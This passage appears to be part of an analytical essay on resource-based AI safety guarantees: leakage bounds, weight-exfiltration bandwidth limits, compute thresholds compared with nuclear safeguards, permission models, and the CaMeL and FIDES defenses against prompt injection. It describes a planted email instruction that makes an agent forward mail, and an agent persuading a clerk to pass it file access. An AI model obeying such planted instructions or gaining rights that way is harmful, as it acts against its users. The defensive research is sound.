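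D is zero if every reply follows from the secret by a fixed rule, or if the replies are independent once the secret is known. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could hold when a question has a single true answer. Neither condition holds when two replies share a random ingredient, as they might if a model remembers earlier conversations. Replies from different models can share one too. If one company's model supplied a random key K and another company's model supplied S xor K, where S is the secret, each company could truthfully certify that its own model had leaked nothing.

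The same assumption limits a result by Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, who work out how many replies an attacker needs. To identify one of n equally likely options with an error rate of at most e, when each reply leaks at most I bits, he needs at least

((1 − e) × log₂ n − 1) ÷ I

replies. With 1,000 options, a 1% error rate and 0.01 bits per reply, that is 887 replies, which a provider could make slow and conspicuous. But the proof assumes that the randomness in each reply is independent of everything before it. Suppose the secret option is written as a ten-digit binary number and disguised with ten coin tosses. The tosses alone leak nothing and the disguised number alone leaks nothing, so I is 0 and the formula demands infinitely many replies. Two are enough.

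### Ten bits and eight trillion bits

How useful a limit on information can be depends largely on how many bits the harmful information contains. A missing choice among 1,000 options is worth log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and one token can carry 16.6. To guarantee that the choice stays secret, a cap on output length would have to be less than one token, which would prevent the model from responding at all. The pharmacy system with 1,000 approved replies also sends about 10 bits at a time, but it is safe because of which replies are on its list. With a different list, those 10 bits could reveal the missing choice.

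A reader who is missing more than one choice needs more information, but still not much. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, meaning the structure of the language determines roughly half of what people write. By that estimate, a 3,000-character page carries about 7,000 bits, and ten pages of instructions carry about 70,000.

Stealing a model requires leaking far more information. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. A 500-token reply can carry at most about 8,300 bits, so a thief who smuggled the weights out in replies would need nearly a billion of them. The necessity premise can also be proved in this case. An exact copy contains all the information in the weights, and by the data processing inequality, no one can produce it from anything that contains less. Compression helps only as far as the weights are redundant.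 If they shrink to a quarter of their size, the thief still has to move 2 × 10¹² bits.

Some developers already use this difference. When Anthropic introduced stronger security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced early limits on the bandwidth of data leaving the computing environments that hold its weights. The company reasoned that because the weights are so large, a low enough limit would make it very hard to get them out before somebody noticed. Sending 8 × 10¹² bits takes about 22 hours at 100 million bits per second and about 93 days at one million.

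A limit on outgoing data works only if every way out is watched, like the windows in Feynman's story about the blocks. A network limit doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, since a terabyte fits easily in a pocket. The weights could also leave inside the model's replies. A billion full-length replies a day have room for a complete set of weights, so a cap on total traffic low enough to protect the weights would shut down the service. The limit has to apply to everything except the replies, and somebody has to check separately that the replies carry no hidden data.

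A more basic objection is that a thief may not need the weights, because he can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them. Glukhov and colleagues mention a related attack, in which an outsider works out some of a model's parameters from its answers to carefully chosen questions. A million replies of 500 tokens carry at most about 8.3 × 10⁹ bits, roughly a thousandth of the 8 × 10¹² bits in the weights. The imitation will not be exact, and its quality depends on much more than the number of bits. Still, nobody has shown that it takes 8 × 10¹² bits to give someone else a model with a particular dangerous ability. The bandwidth limit can support a useful certificate that a particular set of weights did not leave over a particular network, but it can't certify that the model's abilities stayed inside.

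### Who lists the forbidden answers?

To calculate leakage, you need a list of the forbidden answers and the reader's beliefs before he asks, and no meter can supply either. Glukhov and colleagues define for each malicious question a set of answers that count as impermissible knowledge, and their guarantee covers only the prior beliefs that the provider has specified.

The list of correct answers is easy to write for a multiple-choice test, which has one per question, but an open question about how to cause some kind of harm may have many workable answers, including some nobody has thought of yet. If the provider leaves one out, the measure counts everything the user learns about it as zero bits. The measure therefore still relies on a harm predicate, in the form of this list, and the number of bits depends on which answers the list includes.

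The reader's beliefs matter just as much. Suppose a reply names the correct machine setting and the reader believes it completely. The same reply leaks 2 bits if he was guessing among four settings, about 10 bits if he was guessing among 1,000, and 0.15 bits if he was already 90% sure of the correct one. A reader who doesn't know what the machine is for can do nothing with the reply.

The number of bits leaked is also a poor measure of danger. An expert who lacks one setting may need only 10 bits to finish, while a beginner could receive 70,000 bits of instructions and still fail at every attempt. A provider that wants a guarantee has to plan for the expert, and the information an expert still needs approaches zero as their knowledge grows.

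Even with both inputs settled, nobody can measure leakage just by reading the replies. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that a model's ordinary replies can carry information about a secret it holds even when none of them mentions it, so a judge that looks for the secret in the text finds no leak. An auditor can either estimate the leakage, which may miss some of it, or use the upper limit set by the number of tokens, which is certain but far too loose to be useful for advice.

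### Assistance measured in people

A trial can measure what people manage to do instead of counting bits. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

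Measuring how much the models helped requires knowing how the group that used them would have done without them. The internet group's results give a rough estimate, because two large groups chosen at random should be similar on average.

The trial's main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In a pooled analysis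 added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results do not show that the models were harmless. The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the central tasks. So few people succeeded that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since then, so we can infer little from the figures about what current models would add. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

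The trial does suggest that counting bits would be a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, but heavier users were not measurably more successful at growing cells. In the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences, which take as many tokens as correct ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

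The internet group matters most for a certificate because its members were supposed to get no bits from a language model, yet five of them completed the central tasks. Four people in the group admitted to using AI tools occasionally, so if the exit surveys are accurate, at least one of the five finished without any. The necessity premise therefore fails for these tasks, because success required no information from a model. Even a limit of zero leakage could not have made success impossible, and could at most have reduced what the model added.

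## Training compute compared with fissile material

Someone with perfect instructions for a nuclear weapon cannot build one without fissile material, which is plutonium or uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. If there is too little, so many neutrons escape through the surface that the reaction dies out. A skilled designer can reduce the required mass but not to zero, so the necessity premise holds for nuclear weapons.

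### Keeping accounts of plutonium

Fissile material is also nearly conserved. Melting, cutting or dissolving plutonium leaves the number of plutonium atoms unchanged. The number does change when reactors turn uranium into plutonium and as plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has account entries for both changes, "nuclear production" and "nuclear loss," so its inspectors can still expect the totals to balance.

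The inspectors aim to notice if a "significant quantity" goes missing. The agency's 2022 glossary defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235).

These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, and a weapon could contain less. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives still lower estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group. For a small weapon of one kiloton, they range from 3 kg for a builder with little technical skill to 1 kg for a highly skilled one. Moore notes that halving the IAEA's figure would require the agency,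 which is chronically short of money, to carry out about twice as many inspections.

Inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for," or MUF, at each site:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount measured at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the amount measured at the end. The mother in Feynman's story did the same sum with her son's blocks. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If inspectors find only 392 kg, the MUF is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. Inspectors don't need to know how the plant works inside to conclude that plutonium is missing or a measurement is wrong.

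### How much can disappear unnoticed

Such a plant would need very accurate measurements, because 8 kg is 0.1% of the 8,000 kg of plutonium passing through it. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% at plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, which here would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The smallest theft that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors should raise the alarm only when more than about 132 kg (1.645 × 80) seems to be missing. But they would miss a theft of 132 kg half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. They would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft twice that size, about 263 kg.

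Marvin Miller of MIT did this calculation in 1990 for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant and got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

Counting every month would reduce the smallest detectable theft to about 22 kg, because only about 667 kg would pass through between counts. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could also take a few kilograms every month. Repeated measurements average out random errors, but they don't correct a scale that always reads slightly high.

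These problems have occurred in practice. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994, and much of it was powder stuck inside the equipment. Lyman reports that the operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment before it announced in 1996 that the figure was below 10 kg. At the British plant Thorp, a pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and nobody noticed the leak for about eight months, until a discrepancy appeared in the plutonium accounts.

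Inspectors supplement the accounts with seals, cameras and radiation detectors, but the IAEA states that it cannot provide absolute assurance. The accounts cover only the places inspectors know about, and in the 1990s the agency had to expand its approach after nuclear material was discovered at undeclared sites. The physical premise behind the fissile-material limit is sound, but in practice the limit gives only probable assurance.

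### Compute as a resource to count

Several researchers propose regulating AI in a similar way, by measuring the compute, or total amount of calculation, used in training. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second instead measures a machine's speed.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from particular users. Compute is also easy to quantify, and a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues compare training to uranium enrichment and each chip to a centrifuge. They think chips may be easier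 to control in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company, while the controlled goods in the nuclear trade have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

The first line of the resource argument, that a system has at most an amount B of the resource, is fairly easy to establish for compute. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In 100 days they can perform at most

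10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That limit holds for any software. Compute is additive too, so two runs of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP use 10²⁶ in total. Unlike plutonium, it cannot be stored. Time when a chip sits idle is lost, and compute used for one calculation cannot be recovered for another. Compute is therefore not a conserved stock, but the number of chips and the time available limit how much anyone can use.

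*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check compliance with a rule about large training runs. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights stored in memory. Developers would keep records that let them prove which training run had produced those weights. Inspectors would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them. The scheme would not apply to consumer devices and would keep models and data confidential.

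*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds significant similarities between the two inspection problems. In both, inspectors have to check inventories of items with peaceful uses across a whole country, protect secrets and deal with well-funded cheaters. Baker thinks states are probably less willing to pay for inspections of AI, though this could change as the risks become more pressing. Sastry and colleagues add that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them the way they can detect nuclear material.

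### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Some laws already use compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model). Developers of those models have to publish safety information and report certain incidents.

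Neither law forbids exceeding its threshold, but some proposed international agreements would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Their upper limits for a training run are 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ FLOP, so the loosest limit is a thousand times the strictest. The estimates for plutonium differ by a factor of eight, from 1 to 8 kg. They all describe a device that physicists understand well, whereas nobody has a similar theory of how much training a dangerous model needs.

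Measurement error would be a problem for compute as well. If inspectors measured a legal run of 10²⁶ FLOP to within 1%, the error could be as large as 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the biggest run the strictest proposal would allow.

A more fundamental difference is that chip-hours, though physically measurable, show how much computation went into training a model, not what harm it could do. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model that forecasts the weather or one that helps plan an attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), arms control agreements rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but nobody has a comparable method for detecting an AI system's harmful outcomes in advance.

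### Copies cost almost nothing

Every nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material. If one weapon takes 8 kg of plutonium, a thousand take about 8,000 kg. Inspectors who know how much material a state has can therefore put an upper limit on the number of weapons it could build.

Training compute sets no such limit on the number of models. Training uses up the compute and leaves a file of weights, which can be copied any number of times without further training. A one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second. Copying leaves the original in place, so accounting at the original site shows no loss. The bandwidth limits discussed earlier, which guard against weight theft, therefore have to act while the file is leaving.

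The necessity premise of the resource argument therefore applies only to the first copy of a model. Even if a dangerous model could not exist without 10²⁶ FLOP of training, someone who downloads it does not have to supply that compute. Sastry and colleagues consider this a significant limitation of the comparison with uranium. Information about weapon design has often not been enough for a state to build a weapon, but published weights would let a person with moderate expertise avoid the need for training compute.

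The recipient can also modify the model with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, or less than 10²⁴ FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁶. Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers can also give comparable abilities with much less compute. California's definition partly deals with this by adding the compute for later modifications to that of the original run. An inspector applying such a rule needs to know a model's whole history, including modifications by other companies.

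### The required amount keeps falling

The mass of plutonium needed for a chain reaction depends on physical constants, which do not change. The compute needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better training methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year.

If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

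log 10 ÷ log r years.

The table applies this to an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column shows when the requirement would reach 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what one consumer graphics card could perform in a year at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The middle row uses an illustrative rate within the range.

| Yearly reduction | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 9.5 years |
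| 6 times | 1.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.5 years |

The last column is a rough extrapolation. Nobody knows whether such rates can continue for years, and a single card may not have enough memory to train a large model in any reasonable time. But *The Closing Window* also argues, in general terms, that if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, compute limits would probably become infeasible. Before then, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and more and more small clusters could train dangerous models unmonitored.

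*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Her reason is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Forecasting these rates would not be enough for a proof. The estimates describe how much compute the best known methods use, while the necessity premise is about every possible method, including ones nobody has invented. Physicists can calculate a minimum for fissile material from the way neutrons behave, but nobody has a comparable calculation for the compute needed to learn, say, how to design a virus.

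### More compute after training

Training is also only part of the compute that goes into a model's answers. Developers can improve the answers by using more compute each time the model runs, for example by having it write out its reasoning first or by generating many answers and keeping the best one.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 10% of attempts, and its user can recognize a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

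1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The user has gone from probable failure to probable success with no change in training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as a separate loophole in training thresholds. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach an ability, while this technique replaces training compute with compute used later.

Regulators could count the compute used both to train models and to run them, and *Beyond Training* cites work arguing that they need consistent accounts across the two. This would close one gap, but a limit based on today's usage would also go out of date, because the compute needed to run a highly capable model falls as methods improve.

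### The cost of one reply

For weapons assistance, the relevant amount may be the compute for a single answer. Running a large language model takes roughly two operations per active weight for every token it generates. With a trillion active weights and a reply of 500 tokens, that is

2 × 10¹² × 500 = 10¹⁵ FLOP.

An AI chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about one second to generate a reply that takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 100 billion times as much compute. If the model first wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the total for the reply would be about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the training run would still use 500 million times as much.

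A limit on compute per answer that was low enough to block one dangerous answer would block almost every answer, as with limits on energy. A limit on training compute could block the dangerous answer by preventing the model from being built, but only if no smaller model could give the same answer. Sastry and colleagues say one problem for compute regulation is that some specialized models have dangerous abilities but need little compute.

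Deception needs even less compute. In Sahbane and colleagues' war game, the signaller that learned to deceive its opponent had only two settings to learn about, which would take very little compute by the standards of these laws. A developer could argue that persuasive, long-running deception of careful people takes a much larger model. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim, and someone would have to measure how much larger the model must be and repeat the measurement as methods improve.

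### Guessing a key

The necessity premise is much stronger for trying every possible encryption key, a search that compute limits as well as energy. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. At 10²¹ tries per second, an attacker who goes through all of them needs

3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10²¹ = 3.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds,

or about 11 billion years. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through, after more than 5 billion years.

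A compute cap gives a clear guarantee here. The highest speed limit among the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so a cluster at that limit could not make 10²¹ tries a second even if each try took only one operation. An attacker with 10²⁶ operations in total would have at most about a one in 3 trillion chance of finding the key.

The bound is this strong because the designer chose the key at random. Experience with other keys does not help anyone guess it, so an AI system has nothing to learn from them. The designer can also choose the safety margin, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Biology and chemistry, by contrast, have patterns, and a model that has learned them can skip most of the possibilities.

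Like the energy bound, this one holds only if there is no shortcut, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have none. In 1996 Lov Grover showed that a quantum computer could search a list, such as a list of possible keys, in about the square root of the number of entries. For a 128-bit key that is about 2⁶⁴ steps, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is far below a cap of 10²⁶. Nobody has built a quantum computer able to run such a search, and a 256-bit key would bring the number of steps back up to about 2¹²⁸. But Grover's result shows that a new method can reduce the compute a task requires by many orders of magnitude at once.

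### The case for caps without a proof

Supporters of compute limits generally do not claim that a model below the threshold is safe. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which advocates a system for pausing AI development, calls compute thresholds a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk." It accepts that technical progress will soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly. They could test models of different sizes for dangerous abilities and set the threshold accordingly. This seems sensible, though the threshold could still be wrong if the tests miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

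A compute cap can be valuable even if it only delays an ability. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute rules may influence "not whether but *when*" an ability becomes available, and to whom. Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and an effective worldwide cap holds every training run to 10²⁵ FLOP. By the figures in the table, the cap would delay the ability by between seven months and 2.1 years. The delay might be longer, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Sastry and colleagues think society should use the time, and the most powerful chips that remain under control, to develop defenses against the systems that will later run on hardware nobody controls. The value of a cap therefore depends partly on whether anyone develops these defenses during the delay.

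Regulators can also use a threshold to decide which models to examine first. If new abilities tend to appear first in the models with the most training compute, requiring developers to test those models will often catch a dangerous ability when it first appears. The European and Californian thresholds work this way, and this use doesn't depend on the necessity premise. The automatic duties wouldn't apply to a dangerous model below the threshold, but the rule could still be worth having if it covered most dangerous models.

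Like the power cap discussed earlier, a cap on the compute used to run models limits scale. If each reply takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, a cluster limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second can produce at most 1,000 replies a second.

All of these uses depend on keeping the threshold up to date. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such rules at least once a year. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a threshold set at the right level will be 3 times too high by the next annual review, or 60 times too high if the compute needed falls by a factor of 60.

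## Permissions: what an agent is allowed to do

A compute threshold goes out of date as better training methods get more out of the same number of operations. Permissions don't, because an AI agent without access to a company's bank account can't make payments from it, whether its training took 10²³ or 10²⁷ FLOP. An action right is a permission, enforced outside the model, to carry out a given kind of action on a given object, such as "read the client list" or "send email from this account." Ordinary software enforces these rights, so a designer can hope to prove things about that software without understanding the model.

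Rights can be copied, so they are not conserved the way plutonium nearly is. When a manager gives her assistant access to a folder, she keeps her own access, so two people now hold the right. But a system may still let people pass on a right without letting anyone create it. If people can get access to the folder only from someone who already has it, a group with no access and no contact with anyone who has it will never gain it. "Nobody in this group can open the folder" would then be an invariant. Whether a designer can prove such a statement depends on the rules for passing rights on.

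### Rules that no algorithm can analyze

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a permission system as a table. Each row is a subject, meaning a user or a program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Commands change the table. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or deletes rights, rows or columns. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give anyone the right to read it.

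"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) defines the "safety" question as whether a subject can ever acquire a particular right to an object, given a starting table of permissions. The paper proves that in general, and "under surprisingly weak assumptions," no algorithm can answer this question.

The proof shows that the table can simulate a computer. A designer can choose the commands so that rows serve as memory cells, the rights in them as stored symbols, and each command carries out one step of a program. A final command grants the right in question only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

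The question is decidable if each command performs only one basic operation, but this restriction rules out most useful systems. For example, creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a Purdue University lecture, adds that the question stays undecidable in systems where nobody can delete a right. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in a proof about single-operation systems. They corrected both, and the general undecidability result stands.

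As with Rice's theorem, the result covers arbitrary systems, and a designer can choose a system that is easier to analyze.

### Take, grant, create and remove

The textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* contrasts this result with a specific system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year. For that system, an algorithm can answer the question in linear time, roughly in proportion to the system's size. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) developed this approach, known as the take-grant model.

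The model is a graph. An arrow from A to B means that A has some right over B, such as read or write. Two special rights, take and grant, allow rights to move. Only four rules can change the graph:

| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take | A has take over B, and B has a right over C | A gets the same right over C |
| Grant | A has grant over B, and A has a right over C | B gets the same right over C |
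| Create | None | A makes a new object and gets rights over it |
| Remove | A has a right over B | A loses that right |

Consider an office with an AI agent and two separate groups of arrows:

- The agent has take over a scheduling program, which has read over a calendar.
- A payroll clerk has read over a salary file.

The agent can use the take rule to get read access to the calendar. This adds an arrow between the agent and the calendar, but a path through the scheduling program already connected them.

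The other rules can't connect the two groups either. Grant adds an arrow from B to C, but only when A already has arrows to both. Create attaches a new object to its creator. Remove deletes rights, which can split a group but never join two. The agent can therefore never get a right over the salary file, even if it creates a thousand helper programs and even if the clerk tries to help it. An auditor can check this just by tracing the arrows connected to the agent, ignoring which way they point, and confirming that no path leads to the salary file.

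A path between two parts does not always mean that a right can leak, but it can allow leaks in unexpected directions. Suppose the clerk supervises the agent and has take over it. Rights appear to flow only from the agent to the clerk. If both cooperate, however, the clerk's right to read the salary file can reach the agent in four steps:

1. The agent creates a helper program and gets take and grant over it.
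2. The clerk takes the grant right over the helper from the agent.
3. The clerk grants the helper the right to read the salary file.
4. The agent takes that right from the helper.

This can happen even if the clerk is honest, because an agent could persuade him that the helper needs the file for a routine report.

Information can also leak without any transfer of rights. Suppose the only link between the two groups is a shared folder, which the clerk can write to and the agent can read. Without take or grant rights between the groups, the agent will never get the right to read the salary file. But the clerk can copy the salaries into the folder, where the agent can read them.

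### Only connectivity begets connectivity

On many computers, any program can try to open any file by name, and the operating system then checks whether the program's user has permission. In an object-capability system, by contrast, a program can act on an object only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. This reference, called a capability, both identifies the object and grants permission to use it. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) sets out a unified approach to access control based on capabilities.

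One summary of *Robust Composition* gives its principle as "only connectivity begets connectivity." A program can have a reference to an object only if it started with the reference, created the object, or received the reference from another program that had it. So two groups of programs stay separate if they have no references to each other and no common contact. The principle applies the take-grant invariant as a rule for writing software.

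A graph of who has access to what can make a capability system look weaker than it is. According to Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, earlier analyses had "proven" that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies, such as revoking access. Those analyses assumed that the only way to control access was to change the arrows in the graph, but a program placed between two others can also control access.

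For example, a designer may want to let an agent email one client until Friday. Instead of the mail account, she can give the agent a reference to a small forwarding program that sends messages only to that client's address and stops working on Friday. The graph alone shows a path from the agent to the whole mail account, but the forwarder's code shows that the agent can use only a small part of it. Her proof of this limit depends on a few lines of code, not on the agent's billions of weights. ChainCaps, a 2026 design cited in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), applies a similar idea to chains of tools, so that rights can shrink along the chain but never grow.

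### Instructions hidden in the mail

An agent that handles email needs to read incoming messages and send replies. Anyone can write to the inbox, so an attacker can plant instructions there. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent obeys, no right has leaked, because the attacker still can't open the mailbox. But the agent has used its own rights on the attacker's behalf.

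Training models to ignore such instructions helps but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, all of which obeyed some of the planted instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Several groups have therefore moved the defense outside the model.

One such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CapLite* (2026) lists CaMeL's parts as an interpreter, a "privileged" model, a "quarantined" model and a set of security policies for each application. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program, such as "find the emails about the project, summarize them, send the summary to the manager," and the interpreter runs it. The quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary, but it has no tools.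 The attacker's instruction can affect the summary, but it can't add a step to the program or change the recipient.

The interpreter also tags each piece of data with its origin and permitted uses. Before every tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks these tags and allows or blocks the call. If the policies are correct, the guarantee holds even when the quarantined model does whatever the attacker wants.

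The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack environments. The revised version of the CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of the tasks with its protections on, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

CaMeL's main restriction is that it fixes its program before reading any outside data. The program can contain conditions, but it can't respond to instructions that nobody anticipated, so a request like "do everything on my to-do list" is hard to carry out if the list comes from an untrusted source. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out another limit, that each policy applies to one tool call at a time. It extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as a rule that a contract goes out only after a lawyer has approved it.

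### Labels that only get stricter

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Data made from several sources carries the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. Anything based partly on untrusted data is untrusted.

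FIDES checks two main policies. An agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. It may send data only to people with permission to read it. For some tools, satisfying either policy is enough.

Under these rules, an agent that reads one outside email would become useless, because everything it decided afterward would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can attach the variable to a message without reading it, or have an isolated model summarize it. If the planner needs a fact from the email, it can get a yes-or-no answer from the isolated model, which limits the email's influence to one bit per answer.

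*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It warns that a planner could eventually learn everything in a variable, one bit at a time, by asking repeated yes-or-no questions. Its design therefore limits the number of steps an agent can take.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data doesn't flow directly to people without permission to read it. FIDES does not stop those people from inferring things from what the agent does. If an agent emails a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeds $10,000, the supplier learns something about the budget just by receiving the email. Noninterference, the stricter policy described earlier, would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from using any publicly visible tool after reading anything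 secret.

The system was tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages weight the four environments equally.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
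| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, while none succeeded against any design with checks. The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was a real breach.

Under these policies, the share of tasks completed fell by about 34 percentage points. Some of that loss is unavoidable. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Other failures came from the model's mistakes in handling variables. With OpenAI's more capable o1 model, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

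### Asking a person less often

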